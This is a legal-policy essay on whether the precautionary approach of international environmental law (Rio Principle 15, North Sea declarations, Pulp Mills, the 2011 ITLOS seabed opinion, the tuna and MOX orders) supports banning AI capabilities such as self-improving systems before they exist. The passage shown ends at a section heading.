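# The precautionary approach in international law and the case for banning AI capabilities before they exist

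## The question, and the legal terms it needs

The precautionary approach is a rule of international environmental law. Under it, when an activity threatens serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures to prevent that damage. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. States have since relied on the rule in agreements on fishing, dumping waste at sea and trade in genetically modified organisms. Some texts call it the "precautionary principle", but the two names have no settled difference in legal effect.

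Campaigners and some legal scholars now want states to take the same approach to artificial intelligence. Many ask for AI red lines, which are international prohibitions on particular uses, behaviours or capabilities of AI systems. A capability is something a system can do, whether or not anyone has used it to do so. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a civil-society appeal that opened at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and has more than 300 prominent signatories, asks governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026. The organisers endorse no particular line, but one of their examples is a ban on developing systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Such a ban has to be in force before anyone builds the system, because its purpose is to prevent the system from being built.

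Critics raise the prematurity objection, which is that states should not ban an AI capability before it exists or before anyone has proved it harmful.

### The prematurity objection

The objection was argued at length in the debate over a state bill, California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, those trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (elementary calculations) at a cost of more than $100 million. Some duties would have applied before training began, such as being able to shut the model down completely. An analysis for the legislature described the aim as mitigating catastrophic harms from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) quote that phrase in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, where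 they make their own legal case for regulating AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained in *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". Its better argument was that developers would have to certify a model's safety "before the capabilities of a model are even truly knowable". A legal duty has to require something specific, and nobody can tell which safeguards would satisfy it without knowing what the model will be able to do. NetChoice, which also campaigned against the bill, compared the task to gazing into a crystal ball. Outside industry, House Science Committee Democrats published a letter that faulted the bill for its focus on "speculative misuse".

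Ten signatories, most of them from think tanks and advocacy groups, opposed California's SB 1047 in the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024). They described the bill as an application of "the precautionary principle" that would make developers guarantee, before training, that nobody could misuse a general-purpose technology. They also gave an example of how a rule written early can go wrong. A company that trains a model above the cost threshold would be regulated indefinitely, while a competitor that trains one six months later, after computing costs have dropped, might not be regulated at all.

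John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, had made a more thorough version of the case long before, in *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010). He thought it quite plausible that machines would match and then surpass human intelligence, and he did not rule out that some line of research might produce a malevolent one. But he doubted that government was competent to regulate AI, because it "lacks the knowledge to issue a set of clear requirements" for safe AI and has no clear definition of the end product. He therefore preferred modest public grants, with panels of scientists choosing the projects, to a ban. He added that researchers would have trouble obeying a ban even if they wanted to, because they cannot predict which discoveries will advance AI. McGinnis returned to the subject in a 2022 chapter titled *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*.

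Others conclude that regulators should wait until they know more. In *California Legislators Are Not Equipped to Rework Their AI Law* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, responded to a newspaper editorial that had urged California to rework the vetoed bill. Omaar argued that clearer drafting would not solve the problem, because legislators lack the information they need about how harms from AI may arise and develop. A contributor to The Dispatch argues that a regulator who holds authority in reserve is like a firm in an uncertain market, which often does best to defer an investment and keep its options open. Dickinson and Frazier, writing in Lawfare in 2025, add that lawmakers who act quickly tend to get the details wrong, and that their mistakes outlast the technology they had in mind. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that new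 statutes are mostly unnecessary anyway, because the common law, the general rules that judges have built up case by case, already covers technologies that nobody has thought of yet.

The objection to banning an AI capability before it exists doesn't depend on the danger being imaginary, so it can't be answered just by showing that the danger is real. A ban has to describe the capability, and the description of something unbuilt will be partly a guess. A bad guess would forbid useful work and miss the dangerous kind. Mistakes in a treaty are harder to correct because many governments must agree to the change. Waiting seems to do little harm if states can still act once they understand the capability.

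The argument depends mostly on that last step, which supporters of red lines deny. The option to act later is valuable only while acting later would still work. Druzin and colleagues argue that there may be only one chance to get things right with a system more intelligent than its makers, whereas climate change allows some trial and error. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* likewise expect the room for effective intervention to shrink. Both camps therefore argue from irreversibility, because those who would wait fear being stuck with bad rules and supporters of red lines fear a machine that nobody can recall. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, takes a position between them. It argues that governments should avoid overregulating in the short term, since detailed rules should not rest on guesswork. But because the missing knowledge will not turn up by itself,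 it wants governments to build up the information and legal authority they would need to regulate well later.

McGinnis also argued that a global ban would be impossible to verify. A nuclear bomb takes heavy infrastructure, whereas AI research "can be done in a garage", and a country that gave up AI on its own would only strengthen the incentive for rogue states to pursue it. People often confuse this objection with the claim that a ban is premature, but it does not depend on timing. If he is right, a ban will be as futile in twenty years as it is today. His garage description no longer fits the most advanced models, which California's drafters could identify by their nine-figure training costs. But Druzin and colleagues, who want regulation, warn that the barriers to entry are falling fast.

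### Three meanings of "unproven"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "unproven", which people apply to quite different situations.

Sometimes the activity exists and only its harm is uncertain. Fishing a depleted stock is the standard example. In the 1990s Japan wanted to catch extra southern bluefin tuna under an experimental programme, and Australia and New Zealand objected. Boats were already catching the tuna, and all three countries agreed that the stock was very low, but they disagreed about whether it was recovering and how much more fishing it could bear. The parties to such a dispute have data to argue over, and each season adds more.

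In other cases the activity is feasible but rarely carried out. Ocean fertilization, for example, means adding a nutrient such as iron to seawater so that plankton grow and take up carbon dioxide. Researchers have tried it in small patches of sea, but they can only estimate how it would affect marine life across a large area. The most direct way to find out would be to take the risk that worries people.

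Sometimes the activity does not exist. The obvious example in AI is a superintelligent system, one that far surpasses human beings in nearly every intellectual task. There is no record of its effects, and no one has tested it on a small scale. The evidence has to come from theory and from the behaviour of weaker systems, and there is dispute over how much this evidence can show.

Druzin and colleagues instead classify risks by how far scientists agree about them: risks whose existence scientists accept, risks they think possible but of unclear likelihood, and risks whose very existence they dispute. They put human extinction from AI in the last category. For a ban, it also matters a great deal whether anyone is already doing the dangerous thing. The classification doesn't show this, because scientists can dispute whether an everyday practice is harmful or agree that something nobody has built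 would be lethal.

The legal precedents also address different situations among these. A ruling about tuna concerns fishing that is already under way, so anyone who cites it to support a ban on superintelligence has to explain why its reasoning applies to something nobody has built. Proposed red lines vary in the same way. The examples attached to the Global Call range from AI-generated child abuse material, which people already produce, to self-replicating systems. A capability may also go from non-existent to feasible while diplomats are still negotiating about it.

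### Prevention, precaution and due diligence

Precaution grew out of an older duty, prevention, which requires a state to avert harm whose risk is already established. The classic case is the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada, over fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State. In 1941 the arbitrators ruled that no state may permit the use of its territory so as to cause serious injury of this kind in another, where there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. Prevention does not help a neighbour who has good grounds for worry but cannot yet prove the risk, and precaution is meant to cover that case. The two differ in how much people know about the risk, not in how bad the harm would be. Prevention applies if a state hosts an AI system that demonstrably breaks into computers abroad, while a ban on a system that nobody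 has built can only rest on precaution.

Both duties usually take the form of due diligence, which is a duty to make best efforts with the means available, not to guarantee a result. A doctor, for example, owes a patient competent treatment but not a cure. A state has to pass suitable laws, enforce them and monitor the companies under its control. If it does all this and harm still occurs, it has not broken its obligation. How much it must do depends on the danger and on its resources. The signatories of the International Center for Law & Economics letter objected that SB 1047 would require developers to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. Whether or not they read the bill correctly, a guarantee is more than due diligence normally requires, and someone who finds guarantees absurd may still accept a duty to make best efforts.

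### Where international law comes from

There is no world legislature, so we need to ask where any supposed rule of international law comes from and whom it binds. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that have joined it. One example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Customary international law binds states without any signature. It arises when states generally follow a practice because they accept it as law, not merely out of habit or convenience. A general principle of law is a third source, drawn from principles that legal systems recognise, such as the duty to act in good faith. Druzin and colleagues claim that precaution is a general principle of law. This is a large claim, because precaution would then bind even states that never agreed to any precautionary treaty.

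Soft law consists of declarations, resolutions and guidelines that states adopt without being legally bound. Examples include the Rio Declaration and the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning. The organisers of the Global Call list the cloning declaration as a precedent alongside the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, but only the treaty is legally binding on its parties. Soft law can still influence what governments do, and if enough of them come to treat a declaration as obligatory, its content may become custom.

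An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question from an authorised body, such as the UN General Assembly. It does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case, but governments and other courts give it great weight. Several of the most important recent statements about precaution come from advisory opinions.

### May, must and wise

These terms let us separate whether states are allowed to ban an AI capability, whether they are required to, and whether a ban would be wise. These three questions are often confused in the debate over red lines.

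The first is mostly easy, because states may agree by treaty to ban almost anything. A few fundamental norms limit what they can agree to (no treaty can authorise slavery or genocide), but none of them protects the development of AI systems. Governments that wanted to outlaw superintelligence could do so now, on weak evidence or for reasons unrelated to science, without relying on the precautionary approach.

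It is harder to say whether states have a duty to ban AI capabilities before they exist. If there is such a duty, a state that does nothing breaks the law, even if it has signed no treaty on the subject. Druzin and colleagues argue for a duty to regulate, based on precaution and the right to life. Even if they are right, a state might meet that duty through licensing or inspection instead of a ban.

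The prematurity objection is mainly about whether a ban is wise. Chamber of Progress and the signatories of the coalition letter said that SB 1047 was a bad bill, but they did not dispute California's power to pass it. McGinnis thought prohibition futile and imprudent, which is also a policy judgment. No rule about scientific uncertainty can settle how much medical progress to give up for a given reduction in danger, or whether a rival state would cheat.

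The doctrine can still serve as a reason, a duty or a defence. In negotiations, it gives governments a reason they have already accepted elsewhere for not insisting on proof first. If it has become customary law or a general principle of law, it may oblige a state to act when that state would prefer to do nothing. It may also serve as a defence for a state that acts alone. Suppose one country refuses to admit a foreign AI service because of a danger that nobody has demonstrated, and the exporting country complains that this violates a trade agreement. The first country cannot rely on its general freedom to ban things, because it has promised not to restrict that trade without good grounds. It has to show that its fear has some support, and the outcome depends on how much evidence is enough.

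## What Principle 15 says, clause by clause

Governments that argue about how much evidence is enough usually start from the two-sentence text of Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. Much of its vocabulary had already appeared in agreements about North Sea pollution, some of which were stricter.

### From German law to Rio

The idea comes from West German environmental law. Several statutes of the 1970s contained a *Vorsorgeprinzip* (*Vorsorge* means foresight, or taking care in advance), which required authorities to guard against harm early instead of cleaning up afterwards. In 1984 West Germany convened the first international conference on the North Sea, in Bremen. The ministers recognised that damage to the sea can be irreversible, or very slow and expensive to repair, and concluded that coastal states "must not wait for proof of harmful effects before taking action". Their conclusions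 appear in the *Declaration of the International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea* (1984) from OSPAR, the commission that oversees the treaty protecting the North-East Atlantic.

At the next conference, in London, ministers gave the idea two names. In one paragraph of OSPAR's *Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea* (1987), they accepted a "precautionary approach" to the most dangerous substances, and in another "the principle of precautionary action". They also set a target of cutting the quantity of persistent, toxic and accumulating substances reaching the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995. By the third conference, in The Hague, the name had become "the precautionary principle", which OSPAR's *Ministerial Declaration of the Third International Conference* (1990) defines as acting against such substances "even where there is no scientific evidence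 to prove a causal link".

The Rio Declaration extended the precautionary approach from one sea to the whole world. Negotiators working on toxic chemicals had already accepted it for Agenda 21, the conference's action plan, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows negotiations from the developing countries' side. Some states were reluctant, but ozone depletion and global warming put them under pressure to agree. Sand (1993), who had been the conference's principal legal officer, describes the declaration as a bargain in *UNCED and the Development of International Environmental Law*. Developed countries regarded the precautionary approach as essential, along with public participation and the rule that polluters pay. In return, developing countries insisted on a right to development, action against poverty, and wording that gave rich and poor countries different responsibilities.

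The Rio negotiators wrote "approach", while European governments put "precautionary principle" into the Treaty on European Union the same year. The Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 4* (1999) sets the treaty's wording beside other versions of the rule. Taken literally, an approach is a method governments can apply flexibly, while a principle is a rule they can violate. Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois (2019), in *The Role of International Law in the Promotion of the Precautionary Principle*, think negotiators usually choose the word on purpose, because a state that denies precaution is a general rule of law can still agree to follow an approach. In practice they find the difference mostly symbolic. NASCO (2024), the intergovernmental body for Atlantic salmon, gives a more substantial reason why fisheries managers might prefer "approach": their mistakes are unlikely to threaten humanity, and most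 are reversible. By that reasoning, "principle" would be the better word for a technology whose failures might be fatal and permanent.

Even with the softer word, the United States remained worried about legal effect. It filed written reservations to four of the Rio principles, though the Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not list Principle 15 among them. But in September 1992, at a follow-up meeting of the UN Environment Programme, the US delegation led the opposition to a list of eight "concepts and principles" for the future of environmental law, which included the precautionary approach. Delegates removed the whole list from the programme. Sand explains that governments had learned that non-binding declarations tend to gain legal force over time.

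### The two sentences

Under the first sentence of Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, states "shall" apply the precautionary approach "widely" and "according to their capabilities" to protect the environment. The second sentence sets out what the approach requires.

The rule applies only "where there are threats", but it includes no test for telling a threat from a mere worry and does not specify who decides. In London, ministers had at least asked for "reason to assume" that harm was likely. An international tribunal supplied a test in 2011, when it referred to "plausible indications". Principle 15 does not require the threatening activity to exist already, since a threat is about the future.

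The damage has to be "serious or irreversible". The "or" means that the principle covers a disaster from which people could recover in twenty years and, read literally, a small loss that lasts forever. Nobody at Rio defined "serious". In a 2009 case about pollution from a Romanian gold mine, the European Court of Human Rights described the principle as concerning "serious and irreversible damage" (translation by Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois). With "and", the principle no longer covers grave harm that people can eventually repair. The change would make no difference to human extinction, but it might matter for an AI system that could shut down a country's hospitals for a month. The 1992 treaties on the North-East Atlantic and the Baltic don't require the damage to be serious or irreversible.

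The phrase "lack of full scientific certainty" is milder than it looks. Science rarely offers full certainty, so a state that insisted on it could wait indefinitely. Principle 15 rules that out but does not specify how little certainty is enough. A government could accept the principle and still ask for strong evidence, which would have been harder to reconcile with the definition adopted in The Hague.

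Peterson (2006) distinguishes risk, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where people can list the outcomes but not assign them objective probabilities. Under ignorance, they cannot even list all the outcomes. Principle 15 plainly covers uncertainty in Peterson's sense. It is harder to apply under complete ignorance, because someone has to describe the damage before anyone can call it serious or irreversible. Those who fear superintelligence can describe the damage, which is that people permanently lose control of the system, but there is no agreed probability that this will happen.

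Principle 15 addresses only "scientific" uncertainty, so it does not cover doubts about whether a rival will cheat or whether a legal definition will work in practice.

Lack of certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing" measures. This is the operative part, and it is easiest to understand as a reply to a particular argument:

1. Nobody is scientifically certain that the activity will cause the damage.
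2. Measures should wait until somebody is.
3. Therefore measures against the activity should wait.

Principle 15 rejects step 2 but not step 1, and it does not establish that measures must be taken now. A government may still postpone a measure because it would not work, because it costs too much or because another danger is more urgent. Similarly, an employer who may not dismiss a worker for being pregnant may still dismiss her for theft. Principle 15 also does not prescribe a particular measure. A government could act without delay by introducing monitoring, a reporting duty, a cap, a licence or a ban.

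A government that wants to wait for proof can get around the rule against using scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay by saying that it is waiting because of the cost. Sometimes that will be an excuse, but not always. A low estimate of the danger is also different from a lack of certainty about it, so a state that has looked at the evidence and judges the danger remote has not broken the rule. It would break the rule if it refused to estimate the danger until the science was settled.

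Principle 15 refers to "cost-effective" measures, meaning those that achieve their aim at a lower cost than the alternatives. This is a weaker requirement than showing that the benefits exceed the costs, which would often be impossible because the probabilities are unknown. The phrase implies some limit on what precaution can justify but does not specify it.

Finally, Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois read states' "capabilities" as their scientific knowledge and technical means. On this reading, where precaution is binding, it binds every state but requires more of some than of others. A country with advanced laboratories cannot justify doing less by pointing to what a poor country does. Principle 15 doesn't assign anyone to measure capabilities, so each state initially judges its own.

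The drafters could have begun with a direct instruction to act, as the 1992 climate convention does. Under Article 3(3), parties "should take precautionary measures" against climate change, and nearly the same words about scientific certainty follow. The convention uses the weaker verb, "should", even though it is binding and the declaration, which uses "shall", is not.

### Permission, duty and burden of proof

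Because Principle 15 leaves so much open, people have interpreted it in different ways. The Globalist's *Risk and Precaution*, an American official's account of why Washington resists the European version, cites the Swedish philosopher Per Sandin's count of 19 formulations. *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002) found that which side was more precautionary depended on the risk, contrary to the usual view that Europe regulates early and the United States waits for evidence. Most of the formulations fall on a scale with three main positions, according to whether precaution permits action, requires it, or makes those who want to proceed prove that they can do so safely.

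In its weak form, the precautionary approach means that "regulation is permissible in the absence of complete evidence", as *Risk Perceptions in the US and Europe* puts it. This is mainly useful as a defence for states whose trade commitments limit what they may regulate. For example, the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets members adopt provisional measures while the evidence is insufficient.

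On the middle reading, states must act. The first sentence of Principle 15 supports this reading, because "shall" makes applying the approach more than an option. Some judges have gone further within their own legal systems. Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois cite a 2003 judgment in which an EU court held that precaution requires authorities to take appropriate measures against specific potential risks, and to put health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests. By contrast, the European Court of Human Rights wrote in 2009 only that the principle "recommends" that states not delay. Sunstein (2003) describes American statutes in which Congress, without naming the principle, allowed or required regulation on conservative assumptions.

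Even a firm duty to act lets the state choose the measure, so campaigners who want a ban need a further basis for it, which the strongest reading seems to offer.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The activity goes ahead if those who want to restrict it must prove it dangerous, and stops if those who want to carry it out must prove it safe. The burden matters most for an activity nobody has tried, because there is little evidence either way.

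The best-known early example of a stronger formula is Article 11(b) of the World Charter for Nature, a non-binding resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, ten years before Rio. Under Article 11(b), proponents of activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature have to demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. Where the potential adverse effects are not fully understood, "the activities should not proceed". Uncertainty is therefore a reason to stop an activity under the Charter, whereas Principle 15 only rules out using uncertainty as a reason to postpone protective measures. The Rio negotiators did not use the Charter's formula, although the General Assembly had already approved it.

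States have applied the stronger formula to particular activities. In London in 1987, the North Sea ministers agreed that from 1989 nobody should dump material in the North Sea unless there was no practical alternative on land and the material could be shown to pose no risk to the marine environment. Their 1990 agreement required larger towns to treat sewage biologically, or by an equally effective method, unless comprehensive studies satisfied the international authorities that the discharge would do no harm.

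The OSPAR Convention of 1992 prohibited the dumping of low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste at sea, but Britain and France reserved an option to resume after fifteen years. To keep the option, they had to report regularly on scientific studies showing that dumping would not endanger human health or marine life, though neither country had to accept that dumping was harmful. Both gave up the option in 1998.

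Judge Christopher Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice wanted the general law to move in the same direction. In 1995 New Zealand asked the court to reopen an old case to stop French underground nuclear tests in the Pacific. The majority dismissed the request because the old case had concerned tests in the atmosphere. Weeramantry dissented, pointing out that a state complaining of an environmental threat may be unable to prove it because the other side has most of the information. He regarded the precautionary principle as the law's answer to that difficulty. Foreign governments face the same difficulty with AI companies, which know far more about their unreleased models than those governments do.

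Three years later, 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and produced the version that activists quote most. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if some causes and effects are "not fully established scientifically". It places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity rather than the public. Unlike Principle 15, it does not require the threats to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. No government adopted the Wingspread statement, so it is not law of any kind.

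In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice considered whether precaution reverses the burden of proof. Uruguay had authorised mills on a river it shares with Argentina, and Argentina argued that precaution required Uruguay to show that the mills would not cause significant damage. Both countries accepted that a precautionary approach was relevant to their river treaty. In paragraph 164 the court agreed that the approach "may be relevant in the interpretation and application" of the treaty, but held that it did not reverse the burden of proof. Argentina still had to prove its case, although the court expected Uruguay to cooperate by producing evidence it held. Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois wrote in 2019 that no international court had derived a reversal of the burden from precaution.

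*Pulp Mills* concerned only who must prove what when one state sues another, though people often cite it as if it had settled the matter. It did not address a regulator's rules for applicants. Vogel observes that makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives generally have to show that their products are safe before selling them, and hardly anyone regards this as unusual. States could write the same requirement into a treaty on AI, as they did for waste in the North Sea. But after *Pulp Mills*, they cannot assume that the general precautionary approach already contains it.

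### Which kinds of "too early" survive

The prematurity objection combines several complaints. The easiest to answer under Principle 15 is that nobody has proved the harm. House Science Committee Democrats faulted California's SB 1047 for its focus on "speculative misuse". If they meant only that such misuse was unproven, the objection fails even on the weakest reading of the principle, provided that the feared damage is serious or irreversible. If they meant that the fear rested only on imagination, they were denying that there was any threat, and in that case the principle does not apply.

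Principle 15 does not rule out banning a capability before it exists. But it is harder to show that such a ban is cost-effective, because nobody can compare the ban with other ways to control a system whose workings are unknown.

Arguments for waiting to learn more are harder to reconcile with Principle 15. Omaar's argument that legislators lack the information they need about how AI harms may arise comes close to the one the principle excludes. The Dispatch's case for keeping options open is more compatible with it, because a state may postpone a measure to make a better decision later, as long as acting later would still work.

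McGinnis's complaint that government cannot write clear requirements for safe AI is the objection that survives best. Principle 15 does not address it, because the complaint is about the measure rather than the damage. A duty to act does not help much either, since a state could meet that duty by funding better tests of what AI systems can do.

Shifting the burden of proof to developers would remove the need to define dangerous capabilities in advance. A drug regulator requires approval for every new medicine and leaves the manufacturer to supply the evidence, so it doesn't have to describe the dangerous molecule beforehand. A treaty could likewise require approval for every training run above a certain size, which is much easier to define than "self-improvement" or "superintelligence". But the applicant would then have to show that a model is safe before training it. Chamber of Progress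 complained that developers would have to certify a model before anyone could know its capabilities, and that complaint is strongest here. Drug companies can run trials on a few hundred volunteers before they sell to millions, but a developer who may not train the model can test only weaker ones. Unless regulators accept evidence from those weaker models, a requirement to prove safety first amounts to a ban.

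## How much evidence is enough: the 2011 seabed opinion

Principle 15 has no test for what counts as a threat. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) supplied one in its advisory opinion, ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). It held that a state may not disregard "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The opinion concerned mining on the deep ocean floor, which nobody was yet doing commercially.

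### Why Nauru wanted to know

The seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, which lawyers call the Area, holds potato-sized nodules containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The International Seabed Authority controls mining there under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A private company may explore or mine only if a state sponsors it. The Convention binds states but not companies, so the sponsoring state has to impose the rules on the company through national law.

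In 2008 Nauru, a small Pacific island state, sponsored a company called Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. to explore for nodules. Nauru had neither the money nor the technology to do the work itself, and it began to worry about what it would owe if the company caused damage. A state that allows mining on land generally risks only what it already has, such as its natural environment, but Nauru argued that a sponsor in the Area might "face losing more than it actually has". It proposed that the Authority ask for an advisory opinion. In May 2010 the Authority's Council replaced Nauru's detailed questions with three that were more abstract: what sponsoring states must do, how far they are liable when a sponsored company breaks the rules, and what measures they have to take.

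At the time, the Authority had regulations for prospecting and exploration but not yet for commercial mining. Several contractors already held contracts for exploration, which includes testing the collecting equipment. French (2011), in *From the Depths*, calls the system arguably one of the least understood and least operational of its kind. The judges therefore had to decide how careful a state must be about an industry with no track record, which makes their opinion more useful for thinking about unbuilt AI systems than a ruling about an established fishery.

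### From best efforts to plausible indications

The ITLOS judges began with due diligence. The Convention requires a sponsoring state "to ensure" that its company follows the rules. In paragraph 110 the judges interpreted this as a duty "to exercise best possible efforts", not to guarantee the result. They added that the standard changes over time, so measures that were once sufficient may become inadequate as scientific knowledge improves.

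The judges then gave precaution two legal bases. The narrower one is in the Authority's regulations on nodules and on sulphides (metal-rich deposits that form around hot springs on the seabed). Both sets of regulations say that sponsoring states "shall apply a precautionary approach, as reflected in Principle 15". In paragraph 127 the judges held that these words turned Principle 15, a non-binding statement, into a binding duty. The duty keeps the principle's limits, including that it covers threats of serious or irreversible damage and calls for cost-effective measures. It also keeps the reference to states' capabilities, so it may be stricter for developed countries.

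This basis covers only prospecting and exploration for two kinds of mineral. The second is in paragraph 131, where the judges described precaution as "an integral part of the general obligation of due diligence" that applies even outside the regulations. A commentary published by ASIL, the American Society of International Law, points out that the Chamber went further here than the regulations did. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

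1. A sponsoring state must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage that its company's activities might cause.
2. This duty already applies when the evidence about the damage is insufficient, provided there are plausible indications of potential risks.
3. A state that disregards those risks has not taken all appropriate measures.
4. It has therefore failed in due diligence, whether or not any regulation mentions precaution.

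Most of the argument depends on step 2, which the judges did not defend at length. They relied mainly on the tribunal's 1999 order about southern bluefin tuna, where they found the link between due diligence and precaution "implicit", and saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. But step 2 is reasonable even without that support, because if a duty to make best efforts began only once the evidence was sufficient, a state could stay within the law by not looking for evidence.

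The judges said that a state that fails in this duty commits a wrongful act under customary law even if no damage results. To claim compensation under the Convention, however, someone has to prove that damage occurred and that the state's failure caused it. Compensation would be of little use after a disaster that left nobody to claim it, so for the worst dangers the duty has to apply before any damage occurs.

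### On either side of the threshold

The opinion does not define "plausible" or "indications", so the threshold is easiest to understand by looking at cases just above and below it.

Suppose a company wants to collect nodules with a machine that scrapes the seabed. If trials have shown that the sediment it stirs up kills nearby animals, the risk is established and the older duty of prevention is enough. Now suppose there have been no trials, but biologists know that similar animals die when sediment buries them, and engineers expect the machine to stir up a lot of it. Nobody knows how far the sediment would travel or how many animals would die. Paragraph 131 describes this situation, in which there is insufficient evidence about the "scope and potential negative impact" of the activity but some reason to expect harm. Finally, suppose someone fears that the machine will disturb the climate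 but has no observation or mechanism to support this. That fear is conjecture, and under the opinion a state has no duty to act on it.

The threshold is low, far below the one in the Trail Smelter case. The indications only have to be plausible and the risks potential. Nobody has to estimate a probability, so the test suits dangers that have no statistics. But two honest experts may disagree about whether an indication is plausible, and the opinion gives little basis for choosing between them. The sponsoring state decides first, although the ITLOS judges noted that a failure to act reasonably could be challenged before them.

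The opinion also leaves unclear how bad the feared damage has to be. The duty under the regulations concerns serious or irreversible damage, because the regulations refer to Principle 15. Paragraph 131 refers only to "damage" and "potential risks". In their formal replies the judges treated the two duties as one obligation, which suggests that both have the same limits, but they did not say so directly.

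### What a sponsoring state has to do

A state with plausible indications of risk must take them into account and adopt appropriate measures. The ITLOS judges held that a sponsoring state needs laws, regulations and administrative measures, and that a private contract with the company is not enough, partly because outsiders might never see it. The state must keep these rules in force for as long as the company's contract with the Authority lasts, and review them to make sure they meet current standards. It must also require the company to take a precautionary approach, even where the Authority's standard contract does not.

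The company has to assess the environmental effects of its plans in advance, and the state must use appropriate means to make sure it does. Afterwards both must help the Authority monitor the results. One method is to compare an "impact reference zone" with a "preservation reference zone" to see what the work has changed. The state must also apply "best environmental practices". Only the newer sulphides regulations contained that phrase, but the judges read it into the older nodules regulations because standards had risen in the meantime.

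The judges would not relax the general duties for poorer states because they feared that companies from rich countries would set up in poor ones to get weaker supervision, making those countries sponsoring states "of convenience". A developing country can be held to a lower standard only under a rule that expressly allows for differences, as Principle 15 does with the word "capabilities".

The Seabed Disputes Chamber did not order a ban, and nobody had asked it for one. It said that under the Convention, "policy choices on such matters must be made by the sponsoring State", within the limits of reasonableness and good faith. A state may impose stricter environmental rules than the Authority's, and it has no obligation to sponsor anyone. Nauru could therefore have kept its nationals out of the Area by declining to sponsor them, but the opinion did not require this. French reports that in July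 2011 the Council approved the exploration applications that Nauru and Tonga had sponsored.

The Environmental Law Alliance Worldwide (ELAW) drew a stronger conclusion in a legal opinion for civil society groups in Pacific island nations that were considering seabed mining in their own waters. ELAW argued that, given the risks and uncertainties, the precautionary principle leads to "only one plausible result", a moratorium. The 2011 opinion does not go that far. Anyone arguing from plausible indications to a moratorium must also show that nothing less would be an appropriate response. That may be possible if the damage would be permanent and monitoring would detect it too late, but it requires a separate argument, as would a ban on an AI capability.

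As long as evidence is thin, much of a state's job under this kind of duty is to investigate and supervise, which many opponents of early AI bans could accept.

### Tuna and nuclear fuel

ITLOS had already dealt with scientific doubt in two orders for provisional measures. Such measures are temporary but binding, and they hold a situation steady until another tribunal can hear the full case. The Convention allows them in urgent cases, to preserve the parties' rights or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment.

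In ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), Japan argued that its experimental fishing posed no further threat to the stock and was needed to find out whether the stock could recover. The judges said they could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence", but they found that measures were urgent. By 18 votes to 4, they limited Australia to 5,265 tonnes a year, Japan to 6,065 and New Zealand to 420, the catches the three countries had last agreed. By 20 votes to 2, they barred experimental fishing unless the other parties consented or the catch counted towards the country's quota.

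This was a modest restraint, since the three countries could still take 11,750 tonnes a year between them and Japan could continue its research if it caught fewer fish commercially. Australia and New Zealand had asked for an order to follow the "precautionary principle", but the judges wrote only that the parties should act with "prudence and caution". In his separate opinion in *Southern Bluefin Tuna*, Judge Laing (1999) explained that the key to temporary measures under the Convention is whether they are appropriate. On his view, a country asking for them would not first have to prove that the harm would be irreparable.

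In 2001 Ireland tried to stop Britain from opening a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that would make reactor fuel from a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides (MOX). Britain had authorised the plant on 3 October. According to ITLOS's *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), Ireland complained that Britain had never properly assessed the effects on the sea and was relying on an environmental statement from 1993. Ireland wanted the authorisation suspended at once. In the main case, which went to a separate arbitral tribunal, it also asked that Britain not authorise the plant until someone had shown that its operation would cause no deliberate release of any amount of radioactive material into the Irish Sea.

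The judges refused to suspend the authorisation. According to ITLOS's press release, they found that the situation was not urgent enough to require suspension in the short period before the arbitral tribunal was formed. But they held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and Britain to cooperate in exchanging information about the plant's risks or effects.

The same phrase led to catch limits in the tuna case and an exchange of information in the MOX case. The parties in the tuna case agreed that the stock was at its lowest level ever, and boats would keep fishing during the wait. The MOX plant had not started up, and the judges saw no need to stop it within a few months. They did not find Ireland's fears implausible. Still, the MOX order is less encouraging than the tuna order for anyone who wants to halt an activity before it begins.

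### Evidence about something nobody has done

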